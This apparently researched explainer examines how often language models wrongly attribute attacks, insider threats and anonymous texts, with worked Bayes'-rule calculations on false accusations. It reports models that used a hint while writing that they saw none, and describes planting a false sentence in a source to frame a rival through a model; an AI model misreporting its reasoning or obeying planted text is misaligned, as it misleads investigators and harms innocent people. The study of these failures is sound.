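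Every run draws from the same probabilities. If training has left a model with a 90% probability of writing a particular wrong name, about nine runs in ten will give that name. Running the model more times gives a more precise estimate of the 90% but doesn't show whether the name is right. Still, in Ding's data, answers with more agreement between runs were right more often, though the link was weak.

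Some of the agreement came from the order of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1-mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of the questions. Investigators who give a model a list of suspects could run the same check by shuffling the names.

A second company's model is not an independent check either. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 of the shared questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about five expected by chance. The numbers are small, and a few of the questions may have had faulty answer keys. Still, models trained on much the same text are likely to share some mistakes.

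Disagreement is more useful, because at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong. In Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a Google benchmark of questions that people find easy, the five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. When they had to succeed every time across a family of four related prompts, their average fell to 85.8%, so a single try would have missed many of those failures.

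### Whether the written reasons explain the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text is faithful, meaning it reflects what produced the answer, a reader could check whether a model named someone for a bad reason, such as his nationality.

Researchers test the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint such as "I think the answer is B". If the answer changes to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes experiments in which reasoning models used a hint but wrote "I don't see any hints in this question".

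Another method is to cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes, as *Lie to Me* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the part that was cut or changed. The review reports mixed findings on faithfulness. One test of three models, including DeepSeek-R1, found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but it used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. Other work found that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

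In an investigation, an officer's suspicion can act as the hint. Suppose she writes, "We think the caretaker did it. What do the door logs show?" The model might name the caretaker and cite three log entries without mentioning her remark. To a colleague, the answer would look like an independent analysis of the logs.

If an investigator asks the model afterwards why it named the caretaker, it generates the answer by the same process, and that answer may be no more faithful than the first explanation. A detective or defence lawyer can learn more by checking each stated reason against the file. They can also remove the officer's remark, or swap the caretaker's name with a colleague's, and run the question again to see whether the answer changes. This test requires the exact prompt and the exact version of the model. Ding's students did not record which version of GPT-4.1 they had used, and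 nobody could recover it afterwards.

### How often models confabulated in 2026

When the testing company Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall, all but three of the models tested were more likely to confabulate than to answer correctly. The highest accuracy the company reported rose from 57% in April 2026 to 79% in December, achieved by Claude Fable 5.2, even though *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had removed questions that had become too easy.

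Claude Fable 5.2 also had the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it did not get right, so it usually gave a false answer instead of abstaining when it lacked the right one. The net score subtracts one point for each error, the penalty for t = 0.5. At t = 0.9, the same answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, worse than abstaining on every question. The model might have abstained more often if the instructions had included that penalty.

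Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, comes close with 8%. A model can get a low rate by abstaining whenever it lacks the answer, so the rate does not measure how much the model knows.

Newer versions do not always confabulate less. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often five models invent the names of software packages. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and the best did about as well as the best model of 2024. Developers' own figures can be hard to interpret. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the technical report on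 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not always properly explain its evaluations.

Web search reduces errors more for some models and subjects than for others. HalluHard, a deliberately difficult test by Fan and colleagues, asked models questions about law, medicine, research and programming over several turns of conversation. Search cut Claude Opus 4.5's error rate from 60% to 30% and GPT-5.2's from 54% to 38%, but it did not help GPT-5.2 on the legal questions. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation.

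Fan and colleagues checked separately whether each cited source was real and correctly described, and whether it supported the claim. These are the failure rates for the research questions:

| Model | Wrong or missing source | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

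Newer models have since overtaken both models. A language model checked whether the sources supported the claims, and it agreed with human readers about 88% of the time. With search, nearly all the citations led to real sources, but about half of GPT-5.2's claims went beyond what the source supported. An analyst would miss this kind of error if they opened the link, found a genuine report about the right hacking group and read no further.

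## Measured error rates in attributing attacks, insider threats and texts

Researchers have tested language models on the material that investigators work with, including reports on cyberattacks, company login records, phone data and anonymous texts. When models read reports on cyberattacks, their most common error is to pick out a real name that appears in the report but had nothing to do with the attack.

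### Real names from the wrong passage

Security companies' reports on individual attacks often mention other hacking groups for comparison, along with software flaws that played no part in the attack. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 could pick out the right details from 350 reports averaging about 3,000 words. Each model had to extract the group responsible, the attack's start date, the flaws the group exploited and how it got in. Earlier papers had reported precision of 83% to 89% on similar tasks, but they had used single sentences or short paragraphs.

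On full reports, precision was 87% to 89% for the group's name, about as high as in the earlier papers. It was 72% to 77% when the start date also had to be right, 67% to 72% for software flaws and 53% to 68% for how the attackers got in. Further training often made results worse, and GPT-4o's precision on group names fell from 87% to 68%. In a separate test, the models correctly identified the home countries of 70% to 78% of the groups.

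The paper describes the three models, all now long out of date, as inconsistent and overconfident. The inconsistency in reading reports was small, since precision varied by no more than about two percentage points when the researchers repeated each request ten times. They could check calibration only for GPT-4o, whose expected calibration error on group names was 0.16.

Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, ran three newer models on reports from the same collection: the cheap DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and the more expensive GPT-6.1-Sol. On 93 test reports, the cheap models found 96% to 98% of the responsible groups, but only 28% to 34% of the groups they listed were responsible. GPT-6.1-Sol scored about the same as DeepSeek on group names.

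The two papers score answers differently, so these figures do not show that newer models are worse. Suppose a report blames one group for an attack and mentions four others as background. Mezzi and colleagues asked for the responsible group, so a model that named it would have a precision of 100%. Qian counts every group a model lists, so a model that listed all five would have 20%. Precision also depends on how aliases are treated. Some companies write "Winnti Group" where others write "APT41", and in one comparison DeepSeek's precision rose from 39% to 57% when Qian treated such names as equivalent.

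Qian also examined where the extra answers came from, using a sample of 360. After weighting, 65.6% were real groups, flaws or techniques from background passages, 19.9% were relevant to the attack but missing from the answer key, and 1.2% had no support in the text. Qian presents these as shares of the false positives, but the published breakdown includes about 13% that match the answer key, so background passages probably account for about three quarters of the errors.

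Two language models labelled the sample, and a third chose the final label where theirs differed. No person has checked the labels, although Qian plans a spot check. If the labelling models also confuse background with the main event, these shares are wrong. Still, an analyst who checks only that a name appears in the report, without reading what the passage says about the group, would probably miss nearly all of these errors.

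### One false sentence in the file

Qian next added one sentence to each of 45 reports and gave the altered versions to the two cheap models, but not to GPT-6.1-Sol.

| Added sentence | Effect counted | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blames an organisation that was not responsible | Model accepts the organisation | 73.3% | 95.6% |
| Claims the attack used a different software flaw | Model accepts the flaw | 95.6% | 100% |
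| Mentions a fake flaw but says it is unrelated to the case | Model links the flaw to the attack anyway | 26.7% | 4.5% |
| Retracts the real flaw | Model drops the flaw | 34.1% | 76.2% |

Accepting the first two kinds of sentence is not clearly a mistake, because the model had only the report to go on and a person might have believed the altered version too (Qian did not test any people). Linking the attack to a flaw described in the text as unrelated is a clearer error. The models' stated confidence did not help identify the false flaws, since it averaged 98 out of 100 for DeepSeek and 86 for GLM, about the same as for the real ones. Someone could therefore try to frame a rival group by planting such a sentence in a source that analysts give to a model.

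Agreement between repeated runs was a better but imperfect guide. Half of the 30% of group names that DeepSeek gave most consistently were right, compared with about a third of all the names it gave. But in one ranking by consistency, 11 of the first 13 names were wrong.

Sources also conflict without anyone tampering with them. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, sorted the failures of 15 models by cause. For general-purpose models, 25.4% of cases involved conflicting reports and 17.5% involved clashes between outdated and recent evidence. A case could count under both, and the figures cover all kinds of threat analysis, not only attribution. In one example, a model linked suspicious traffic on a financial network to the malware QakBot because the traces looked similar, but the traffic came from another program, IcedID.

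GPT-5 scored 89% on linking activity to a known group and 71% on attributing a whole campaign. It did less well at recognising false flags (clues that attackers plant to implicate someone else), with an F1 score of 0.68, though no other model did better. The breakdown by cause is less certain than these scores because language models, including some of those tested, assigned nearly all the labels.

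### Culprits missing from the list

A program that must choose from a fixed list can't be right when the culprit isn't on it. Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026) measured how much this matters when attributing malicious files in *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*. They used conventional classifiers rather than language models, but any tool that must always pick a name has the same problem.

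Their first collection contained files from 12 hacking groups. They removed one group from the training data, tested the classifier on files from all 12, and repeated this for each group. Precision, weighted by group size, averaged 78%, down from 91% when no group was missing. It fell to 54% when they removed the Gorgon Group, which supplied the most files. The classifier attributed many of that group's 193 test files to APT28 or APT29. Analysts suspect that Gorgon operates from Pakistan and that the other two are Russian, so these errors would have pointed to the wrong country as well as the wrong group.

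The researchers then built a version that abstains unless the evidence for a group is strong. It abstained on an average of 88% of the files from missing groups, but only 53% of those from Gorgon. In the hardest test, the classifier was trained on 12 groups, and 87% of the files came from 60 others. It abstained on 94% of the files from those 60 groups and named a group for 70% of the files from the 12 it was trained on.

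The paper reports a precision of 92% for this test, but the names the classifier gave must have been wrong much more often than that figure suggests. Of every 1,000 files, 870 came from unknown groups. The classifier named a group for 6% of these, or about 52 files, and was wrong every time. It also named a group for 70% of the 130 files from known groups, or 91 files. At least 52 of the 143 names, or 36%, were therefore false. The published figure seems to count correct abstentions as successes. Abstaining correctly is useful, but an analyst who has been given a name needs to know how often the names are right.

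### Three tries at one answer

*AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes an attribution system that searches 2,199 threat reports for passages that resemble the clues in a new case. A language model then names the two most likely groups, out of more than 150 known ones, and writes a justification.

Rani and Shukla tested AURA on 30 reports published after the models' training data ended. With GPT-4o, the first of the two names AURA gave was right for 19 reports (63%), and at least one was right for 22 (73%). But the researchers ran each case three times and counted a success if any answer was right. An investigator who got three different answers would not know which was right.

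This way of counting can make a weak tool look much better. If a model has a 28% chance of being right on each try and the tries are independent, all three will be wrong about 37% of the time (0.72³), so the model will score 63%, the same as AURA. If the model always gives the same answer, it must be right 63% of the time to get that score. Repeated runs usually agree in part, so AURA's accuracy on a single try is probably between 28% and 63%. The sample is also small, and with 19 successes in 30 cases, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 78%, even by the generous measure.

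AURA gave plausible reasons for its wrong answers. Its first choice for a Trend Micro report on APT28 was APT29, which it justified by citing matching targets and techniques. GPT-4o rated the system's justifications 8.9 out of 10 for fluency and 8.6 for informativeness, but the rating instructions did not cover whether the named group was correct.

### The employee whose login was stolen

Evidence can also point to the right account but the wrong person. Flynt included such a case in OrgForge-IT, the simulated company whose records ten models examined for insider threats. On day 19, Jax, an employee who is stealing data, phones his colleague Chris to trick him into giving access to his account (voice phishing, or vishing). Seventeen minutes later, someone signs in to Chris's account, and the system records the login under Chris's name.

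The models worked in stages. They first read everyone's records a week at a time and picked out employees who showed at least two warning signs. They then received the full record of each person they had picked, including linked phone calls, and returned a verdict of innocent, suspicious or likely threat. All ten models picked out Chris, and all ten connected the phone call to the login. The record also contained evidence that Chris had not made that login himself:

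| | The login after the call | Chris's usual logins |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Mac | iOS or Android device |
| Second check at login | One-time code | Push notification or text message |
| Network | Home internet connection | Company network |
| Other work at the time | None | Normal use of Zoom and the task tracker Jira that day |

Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 used this evidence to link the strange session to Jax's call and returned a verdict of innocent for Chris. Opus's explanation was that neither the device nor the second check matched Chris's habits, and that his normal work had continued that day. One person was unlikely to be running both sessions at once, so somebody else was probably using the account.

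The other eight models classed Chris as suspicious or as a likely threat. Mistral Large and GLM-5 chose "likely threat" and listed social engineering among Chris's own actions, although Jax had used it on him. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classed him as suspicious, even though its answer included the evidence that cleared him: all his other logins that day came from his known device on the company network. A reviewer could have corrected that verdict, but only by reading the whole answer.

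The answer format may have contributed to some of these errors, because none of the three verdicts fits an innocent person whose account needs urgent attention. DeepSeek v3.2 labelled Chris a victim of social engineering but also called him suspicious, which the scoring counts as a false accusation. The word "suspicious" may have referred to his account. The format does not explain the errors of Mistral Large and GLM-5, which treated Chris as the attacker.

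When Flynt replaced the formal rules with conversational ones, Devstral and Opus still accused no innocent people. Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each continued to accuse one innocent person, even after Flynt gave them worked examples that included a vishing case. Under the conversational instructions, Opus correctly described Chris as a victim of social engineering, but the automatic scorer counted this as a failure to detect the trick because the wording did not match the expected label.

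The requirement for two warning signs also excluded a third insider, Jordan, from the main ranking, because Jordan's only warning sign was a secret access key carelessly left in some code. Flynt handled such cases with a separate scan, so the models' perfect sensitivity in the main ranking covers only the other two insiders.

The data are synthetic, and the finding about stolen logins rests on one innocent person. All ten models judged the same case, so the result gives no general error rate for hijacked accounts. The models might have split differently on a victim with different habits. The task was also easier than it would be at many companies, because the records were complete and a data field linked the phone call to the login. A real company might have no record of the call. Flynt did not ask human analysts to judge the same records, and developers have released stronger models since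 the test in March 2026.

### Ordinary activity that looks like an attack

In Chris's case, an attacker really had entered the account. Models also raise alarms about records in which nothing is wrong. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, tested five models on system logs, the records a computer keeps of the programs it runs, the files it opens and the connections it makes. The researchers cut the logs into chunks and asked whether each chunk showed an attack. These are the results on logs from DARPA, the US defence research agency:

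| Model | Attacks found | Innocent chunks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 (17%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 (79%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 (80%) |

All five models have a sensitivity of 100%, but this is much weaker evidence of skill for some than for others. A model was credited with finding an attack if it flagged any chunk of the log that contained it, and these logs were three to seven chunks long. A program that flagged 80% of chunks at random would find all five attacks about 99% of the time, while one that flagged 8% at random would do so less than 1% of the time. GPT-5 was therefore clearly telling attacks from ordinary activity, but the Gemini models' perfect score is almost no evidence that they were.

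According to Anand and colleagues, the explanations for false alarms suggest that the models reacted strongly to unusual names and bursts of activity. The data format also mattered. On logs the researchers recorded themselves, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 18 of 21 innocent chunks in a condensed format and 7 of 32 in the original format, although the two sets did not cover exactly the same recordings. Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates are a poor guide to current products.

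Error rates can be much lower when the model only has to extract facts. Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, had a model extract names, addresses, messages and other details from 2,000 rows of phone data from a forensics competition with known answers. The model extracted 42 items, and 40 were correct, a precision of 95%. The paper also reports a sensitivity of 100%, but the researchers assumed that the model had missed nothing instead of measuring what it missed.

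A model that alters an email address even slightly during extraction could lead investigators to a stranger's account. The researchers told their model to correct inconsistencies and remove stray characters. In the paper's example, an email address in the phone's database begins "heisenbergercarro", but the cleaned-up version begins "heisenbergcarro". The model gave this version a confidence of 10 out of 10. The difference may be a typing error in the paper.

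### Who wrote a text

Linguists attribute anonymous texts by comparing habits such as word choice, punctuation and the frequency of common words. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, gives the example of the Unabomber, whose manifesto shared 12 expressions, including "at any rate" and "presumably", with the writings of Ted Kaczynski. In an experiment that Mikros cites, Hu and colleagues used a language model, Llama 3 70B, to match each film review or blog post to one of ten authors. The model was right about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

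In this closed-set test, the true author was always among the ten, so the score does not show whether the model would abstain if someone else had written the text. Results in one language may not hold in another. Mikros describes a study in which the same people wrote on the same topics in English and Greek, and attribution was significantly more accurate for the English texts.

Someone could also ask a model to write a threat in another person's style to frame them. Mikros found that GPT-4o's imitations of literary authors remained distinguishable from the authors' real work. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that prompted imitations did not evade methods for deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. These results are about models that simply try to sound like someone. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate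 Individual Authors?* (2026), which tested six models on English-language reviews, points out that a determined attacker could also instruct the model to avoid detection. Newer models may also be better mimics. Mikros cites a study of Japanese texts in which OpenAI's o1 wrote more like a human than the earlier GPT-4o did.

Another attribution task is deciding whether a person or a model wrote a text. A false positive can lead to an accusation of cheating, or cause an investigator to dismiss a genuine statement as machine-written. Mikros reports that detectors have high false positive rates for non-native English speakers. One possible reason is that models tend to produce standard grammar and common phrasing, and careful writers in a second language may do the same.

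An overall error rate can hide this difference. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 human-written texts, 900 by native speakers and 100 by non-native speakers, each by a different person. It wrongly flags 1% of the first group (9 texts) and 20% of the second (20 texts). The overall false positive rate is 2.9%, but a non-native speaker is 20 times as likely as a native speaker to be falsely accused. A developer would have to report the rate for each group separately to reveal this.

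## Why rare threats and large searches produce false accusations

In the first section's invented example, a company reviewed 1,000 employees after a leak, and 40 of them had copied data. Culprits are usually much rarer than that when an organisation screens its whole workforce or searches the internet for the author of a message. Most of the people accused can then be innocent, even if the tool seldom makes mistakes, because innocent people far outnumber culprits.

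### From error rate to precision

Precision depends on the base rate b, the sensitivity S and the false positive rate F. If a company screens N people, bN of them are culprits and the tool flags S × bN of those. The other (1 − b)N people are innocent and the tool flags F × (1 − b)N of them. To get the precision, divide the first number by the sum of the two. N cancels out, which leaves a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives:

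precision = (b × S) / (b × S + (1 − b) × F)

Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, three of whom are stealing data, and it screens everyone with a model that never misses a thief. Suppose also that the model wrongly flags 2.1% of innocent employees, which was the false positive rate (one of 48) for most of the models in Flynt's simulated company before any wrongdoing began.

The model flags the three thieves and about 210 of the 9,997 innocent employees. Its precision is about 3 out of 213, or 1.4%, so about 70 of every 71 people it flags are innocent.

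The 2.1% is a rough estimate. It comes from the first stage of Flynt's test, before the models had read anyone's full record, and it rests on one error among 48 people, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.05% to 11%. Even at 0.05%, the model would flag about five innocent people along with the three thieves, so most of the people flagged would still be innocent.

To reach a precision of 90%, the model could flag only one innocent person for every nine thieves. With three thieves and 9,997 innocent people, that allows an average of a third of a false positive, so the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 30,000. The table shows the precision for other combinations, assuming that the model finds every thief.

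| False positive rate | 3 thieves in 10,000 | 100 thieves in 10,000 | 1,000 thieves in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 1.4% | 32% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 23% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 90% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the same model as 84% precise or 1.4% precise, depending on how many thieves its test data contained. Test data often contains a high proportion of culprits, because researchers need enough of them to measure sensitivity. A buyer therefore has to recalculate precision with a realistic base rate.

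Repeating the screen every month makes the problem worse. If the errors fall on different people at random, the model will flag about 22% of innocent employees, or some 2,200 people, at least once within a year. If the model makes the same mistakes each time, the total stays near 210, but it flags those people every month, and a manager could easily mistake the repetition for confirmation.

### Odds and two fallacies

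Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect is responsible than if someone else is. For a flag, it is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 1 ÷ (1/48) = 48. Before the screen, the odds that a given employee is a thief are 3 to 9,997, or about 1 to 3,330. A flag multiplies these odds by 48, to about 1 to 69, or again a probability of 1.4%.

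The same flag can indicate a much higher probability of guilt for someone who was already under suspicion. Suppose other evidence had put the chance that an employee was stealing data at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A flag would raise the odds to 48 to 9, or a probability of 84%.

In the company of 10,000, the model flags 2.1% of innocent people, but 98.6% of the people it flags are innocent. Confusing these two probabilities is called the prosecutor's fallacy. A prosecutor would commit it by arguing that, because the model flags only 2.1% of innocent people, there is a 97.9% chance that the person it flagged is guilty.

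The defence attorney's fallacy is the opposite error. A lawyer might argue that the flag can be ignored because the model also flagged 210 innocent people, so her client has only a 1 in 71 chance of being guilty. That figure is right if nothing else is known about the client. But if there is other evidence against the client, the flag multiplies the odds of guilt based on that evidence by 48, which is a substantial increase.

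This multiplication works only if the flag and the other evidence are independent. If a manager suspected the employee because of a login at 1 a.m., and the model flagged her because of the same login, multiplying by 48 counts the login twice.

### Finding a suspect by searching

Someone trying to identify an anonymous forum user may start with no suspect. Suppose the user's posts mention a city, a former employer and beekeeping, and one adult in 100,000 fits all three. If the police already suspect a woman because she paid for the account, and then find that she fits, the match is strong new evidence against her, with a likelihood ratio of up to 100,000.

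If the police instead have a program search a million profiles for people who fit, it should find about ten innocent people by chance. If the real user is also among the million, there are about 11 matches, and each has about a 1 in 11 chance of being the right one. If not, all the matches are wrong. A match has the same likelihood ratio as before, but the starting odds are now about a million to one against each person in the pool.

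Confirming a match also requires evidence that the search did not use. An officer who opens the profile of one of the ten and notices that she keeps bees has learned nothing new, because the program selected her for that. A close resemblance can still persuade investigators, as in 2004, when a database search led the FBI to match a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to an innocent American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield.

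Searching helps only when the police know for certain that the real user is in the pool, and the search reliably checks everyone and finds exactly one match. The search has then also ruled out everyone else. Police can rarely be certain that the pool includes the real user.

Lermen and colleagues measured how the size of the pool affects language models. They started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, after removing names, links and other direct identifiers from the accounts. The method has four steps:

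1. A model condenses each person's posts or profile into a short biography.
2. Software converts the biographies into lists of numbers, so that similar biographies get similar numbers, and retrieves the 100 closest accounts.
3. A cheap model picks the most likely of the 100 or abstains, and a more capable one, GPT-5.2, checks the pick.
4. GPT-5.2 gives a confidence score, and the method names the account only if the score is above a threshold.

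The table shows the share of people the method found at 90% precision, with and without the models' reasoning in steps 3 and 4.

| Accounts in the pool | Found with reasoning | Found by similarity alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 80% |
| 100 | 82% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 40% |
| 89,000 | 55% | 27% |

Precision stays at 90% in every row because the researchers chose a threshold for each pool that gave that precision. Larger pools therefore reduce the number of correct matches rather than raise the share of wrong names. An investigator who chose a threshold on a small pool and then searched a large one would probably get more wrong names instead. To choose the right threshold, the investigator would need many solved cases from a pool of the same size.

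The researchers extend the trend to larger pools with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the share of people found falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the pool. By this estimate, the method would find 45% of people among a million accounts and 27% among 100 million. These are projections, and the largest pool they tested had fewer than 100,000 accounts.

More evidence about a person makes a match more reliable, as the odds formula predicts. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users into those from the site's main film forum and those from several smaller ones, then tried to match the two halves using only the films each half discussed. At 90% precision, the method correctly matched 3% of the users whose halves shared one film and 48% of those whose halves shared ten or more. Someone who has posted little is hard to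 identify correctly, and an investigator who insists on a name anyway is likely to get a wrong one.

### When the right person is not in the pool

Every person in the tests above had a match in the pool. So did all 338 Hacker News users in the earlier trial, in which the researchers' web-searching agent had a precision of 90%.

The agent did less well on some other groups. Among 25 academics on Reddit, it named 13 correctly and five wrongly, a precision of 72%. It also tried to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published. It gave 11 names, and the researchers judged nine to be right. They had no answer key, so they had to compare each interview with the scientist's public record. Investigators usually wouldn't have an answer key either.

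In section 6.4 of their paper, Lermen and colleagues work out what happens when some people have no match in the pool. They write π for the share of people who do have one, and use three rates:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a match whom the method names correctly.
- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of people with a match whom it names wrongly.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of people without a match for whom it gives any name at all.

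The precision is then:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

This is Bayes' rule with an extra term for naming the wrong person when the right one was available. For the agent, TPR is 226 out of 338, or 67%, and FMR is 25 out of 338, or 7.4%. Its FPIR is unknown, since everybody had a match. If it were also 7.4%, precision would fall as follows:

| Share of people who can be found (π) | Precision |
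|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 1% | 8% |

The real FPIR could be lower, if the agent notices that nobody fits well, or higher, if it settles for the next best candidate.

Under the researchers' own formula, precision falls as π falls, however low the false positive rate, so how low the rate must be depends on π. They therefore go too far when they write, elsewhere in the paper, that with a low enough false positive rate a guess is likely to be correct "independent of the setting". They argue that their results carry over to real investigations because a well-calibrated method should not guess wrongly more often on ordinary profiles than on test profiles.

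To measure the effect, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments into an earlier and a later half, at least a year apart, and tried to match the halves. They searched a pool of 10,000 later halves for matches to 10,000 earlier halves, only 5,000 of which had a match in the pool. From the results, they calculated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the method would still find at least 9% of those people, with 90% of the matches it reported being correct.

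That would be a remarkable result, but 5,000 people without a match are too few to establish it. In a search for a million people, of whom 100 have a match, the method would correctly name 9% of the 100, or nine people. To maintain 90% precision, it could give only one wrong name for the other 999,900 people, an FPIR of about one in a million.

The lowest rate above zero that a test on 5,000 people can measure is 1 in 5,000, so the published figure must be based on no errors above the chosen threshold. If the true rate were 1 in 5,000, a test of this size would still have a 37% chance of finding no errors. At that rate, the method would give about 200 wrong names along with the nine correct ones, and its precision would be 4% instead of 90%. The paper acknowledges that its estimates vary a lot when matches are very rare.

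The wording of the prompt may also matter. In this experiment, the researchers asked the model which candidate, "if any", was the same person, but then told it to answer only with the number of the best match. The model could not answer "none of them", so the method could abstain only by discarding low-scoring matches. According to the paper's appendix, the similarity scores used in the simplest version were barely better than chance at separating people with a match from people without one.

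An investigator usually does not know π. The person who wrote a threatening message may have no public profile, or may have one under another name in a language the tool did not search. Before relying on a name, an investigator needs some reason to think the right person could be found at all.

### Whether a second test solves the problem

A company can treat a flag as a first step and test everyone on the list again. This works well if the second test is independent of the first. Suppose a second model, like the first, finds every thief and flags one innocent person in 48. It flags about four of the 210 innocent people on the list, so precision rises from 1.4% to 41%. A third such test would leave an average of 0.1 innocent people on the list and raise precision to 97%. A single follow-up test could also raise precision to 90% if its false positive rate were about 1 in 630.

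But requiring several tests to agree can miss culprits. If three independent tests each identify 80% of thieves, only 51% of thieves will test positive on all three.

The larger difficulty is independence. It means that an innocent person whom the first model flagged is no more likely than any other innocent person to be flagged by the second. But if an employee looks suspicious because she works at night from a new laptop, a second model that reads the same logs will probably find her suspicious too. What matters is therefore the share of the first model's false positives that the second model repeats:

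| Share of the 210 flagged again | Innocent people left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 48 (independent errors) | 4 | 41% |
| 10% | 21 | 13% |
| 50% | 105 | 3% |
| 100% | 210 | 1.4% |

Adding models does not remove errors that they all share. If every model flags the same tenth of the false positives, those 21 people stay on the list however many models the company runs, and with only three thieves, precision can't rise above about 13%.

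Eight of the ten models in Flynt's test shared such an error when they failed to clear Chris, the employee whose account a colleague had hijacked. The models came from several companies in different countries, but a majority vote among them would still have gone against Chris. This is only one case, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also shared more wrong answers on Ding's science questions than chance would explain.

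In the same test, a second review prevented most of the false accusations. Llama 3.3 70B initially flagged 41 employees, only two of whom were culprits that counted towards the score, a precision of 5%. After reading each person's full record, it cleared 38 of the 39 innocent people and accused only three people, raising its precision to 67%. The same model made both decisions, but in the second stage it had information it lacked in the first, such as each person's complete timeline and chat history.

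New information therefore seems to matter more than a new model. In Chris's case, the company could have asked him about the phone call or checked whether he owned a Mac. A model's misreading of the login records would not affect either answer.

### Reports from AI companies to the police

AI companies also screen very large numbers of people when they check users' conversations for signs of planned violence. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), conversations about violence with ChatGPT may be "fictional, historical, political, personal, or potentially dangerous", and the company trains the model to recognise the difference.

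*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes how OpenAI handles suspected real threats. An automated system flags conversations, and trained staff review them in context. OpenAI informs the authorities if it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time. It did so more than 200 times between July and September 2026.

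OpenAI says these referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". But Rijo points out that the company did not publish how many referrals led to an arrest or a charge, which countries they went to, or how many users and conversations they were drawn from. The number of false accusations among them is therefore unknown.

A system that searches a large population for a rare threat can flag mostly innocent people even if it seldom makes mistakes. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence, and its automated system flags all 100. If the system also flags one in every 100,000 innocent users, it flags about 1,000 innocent people, and its precision, the share of flagged users who are real plotters, is only 9%. To raise precision to 91%, staff would have to clear 99% of the innocent people without clearing any of the plotters.

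Staff who read only the conversation that triggered the flag do not provide an independent test. A user writing a convincing first-person crime story, or venting about an ex-husband, could trigger the flag and also look dangerous to the staff. The police can find out more by visiting the user, but by then the user has already been accused.

The outcomes of two cases are partly known. 박 (2026) reports in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described waiting for her in the car park of a sports centre and claimed he had bought several guns. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he had not owned any guns.

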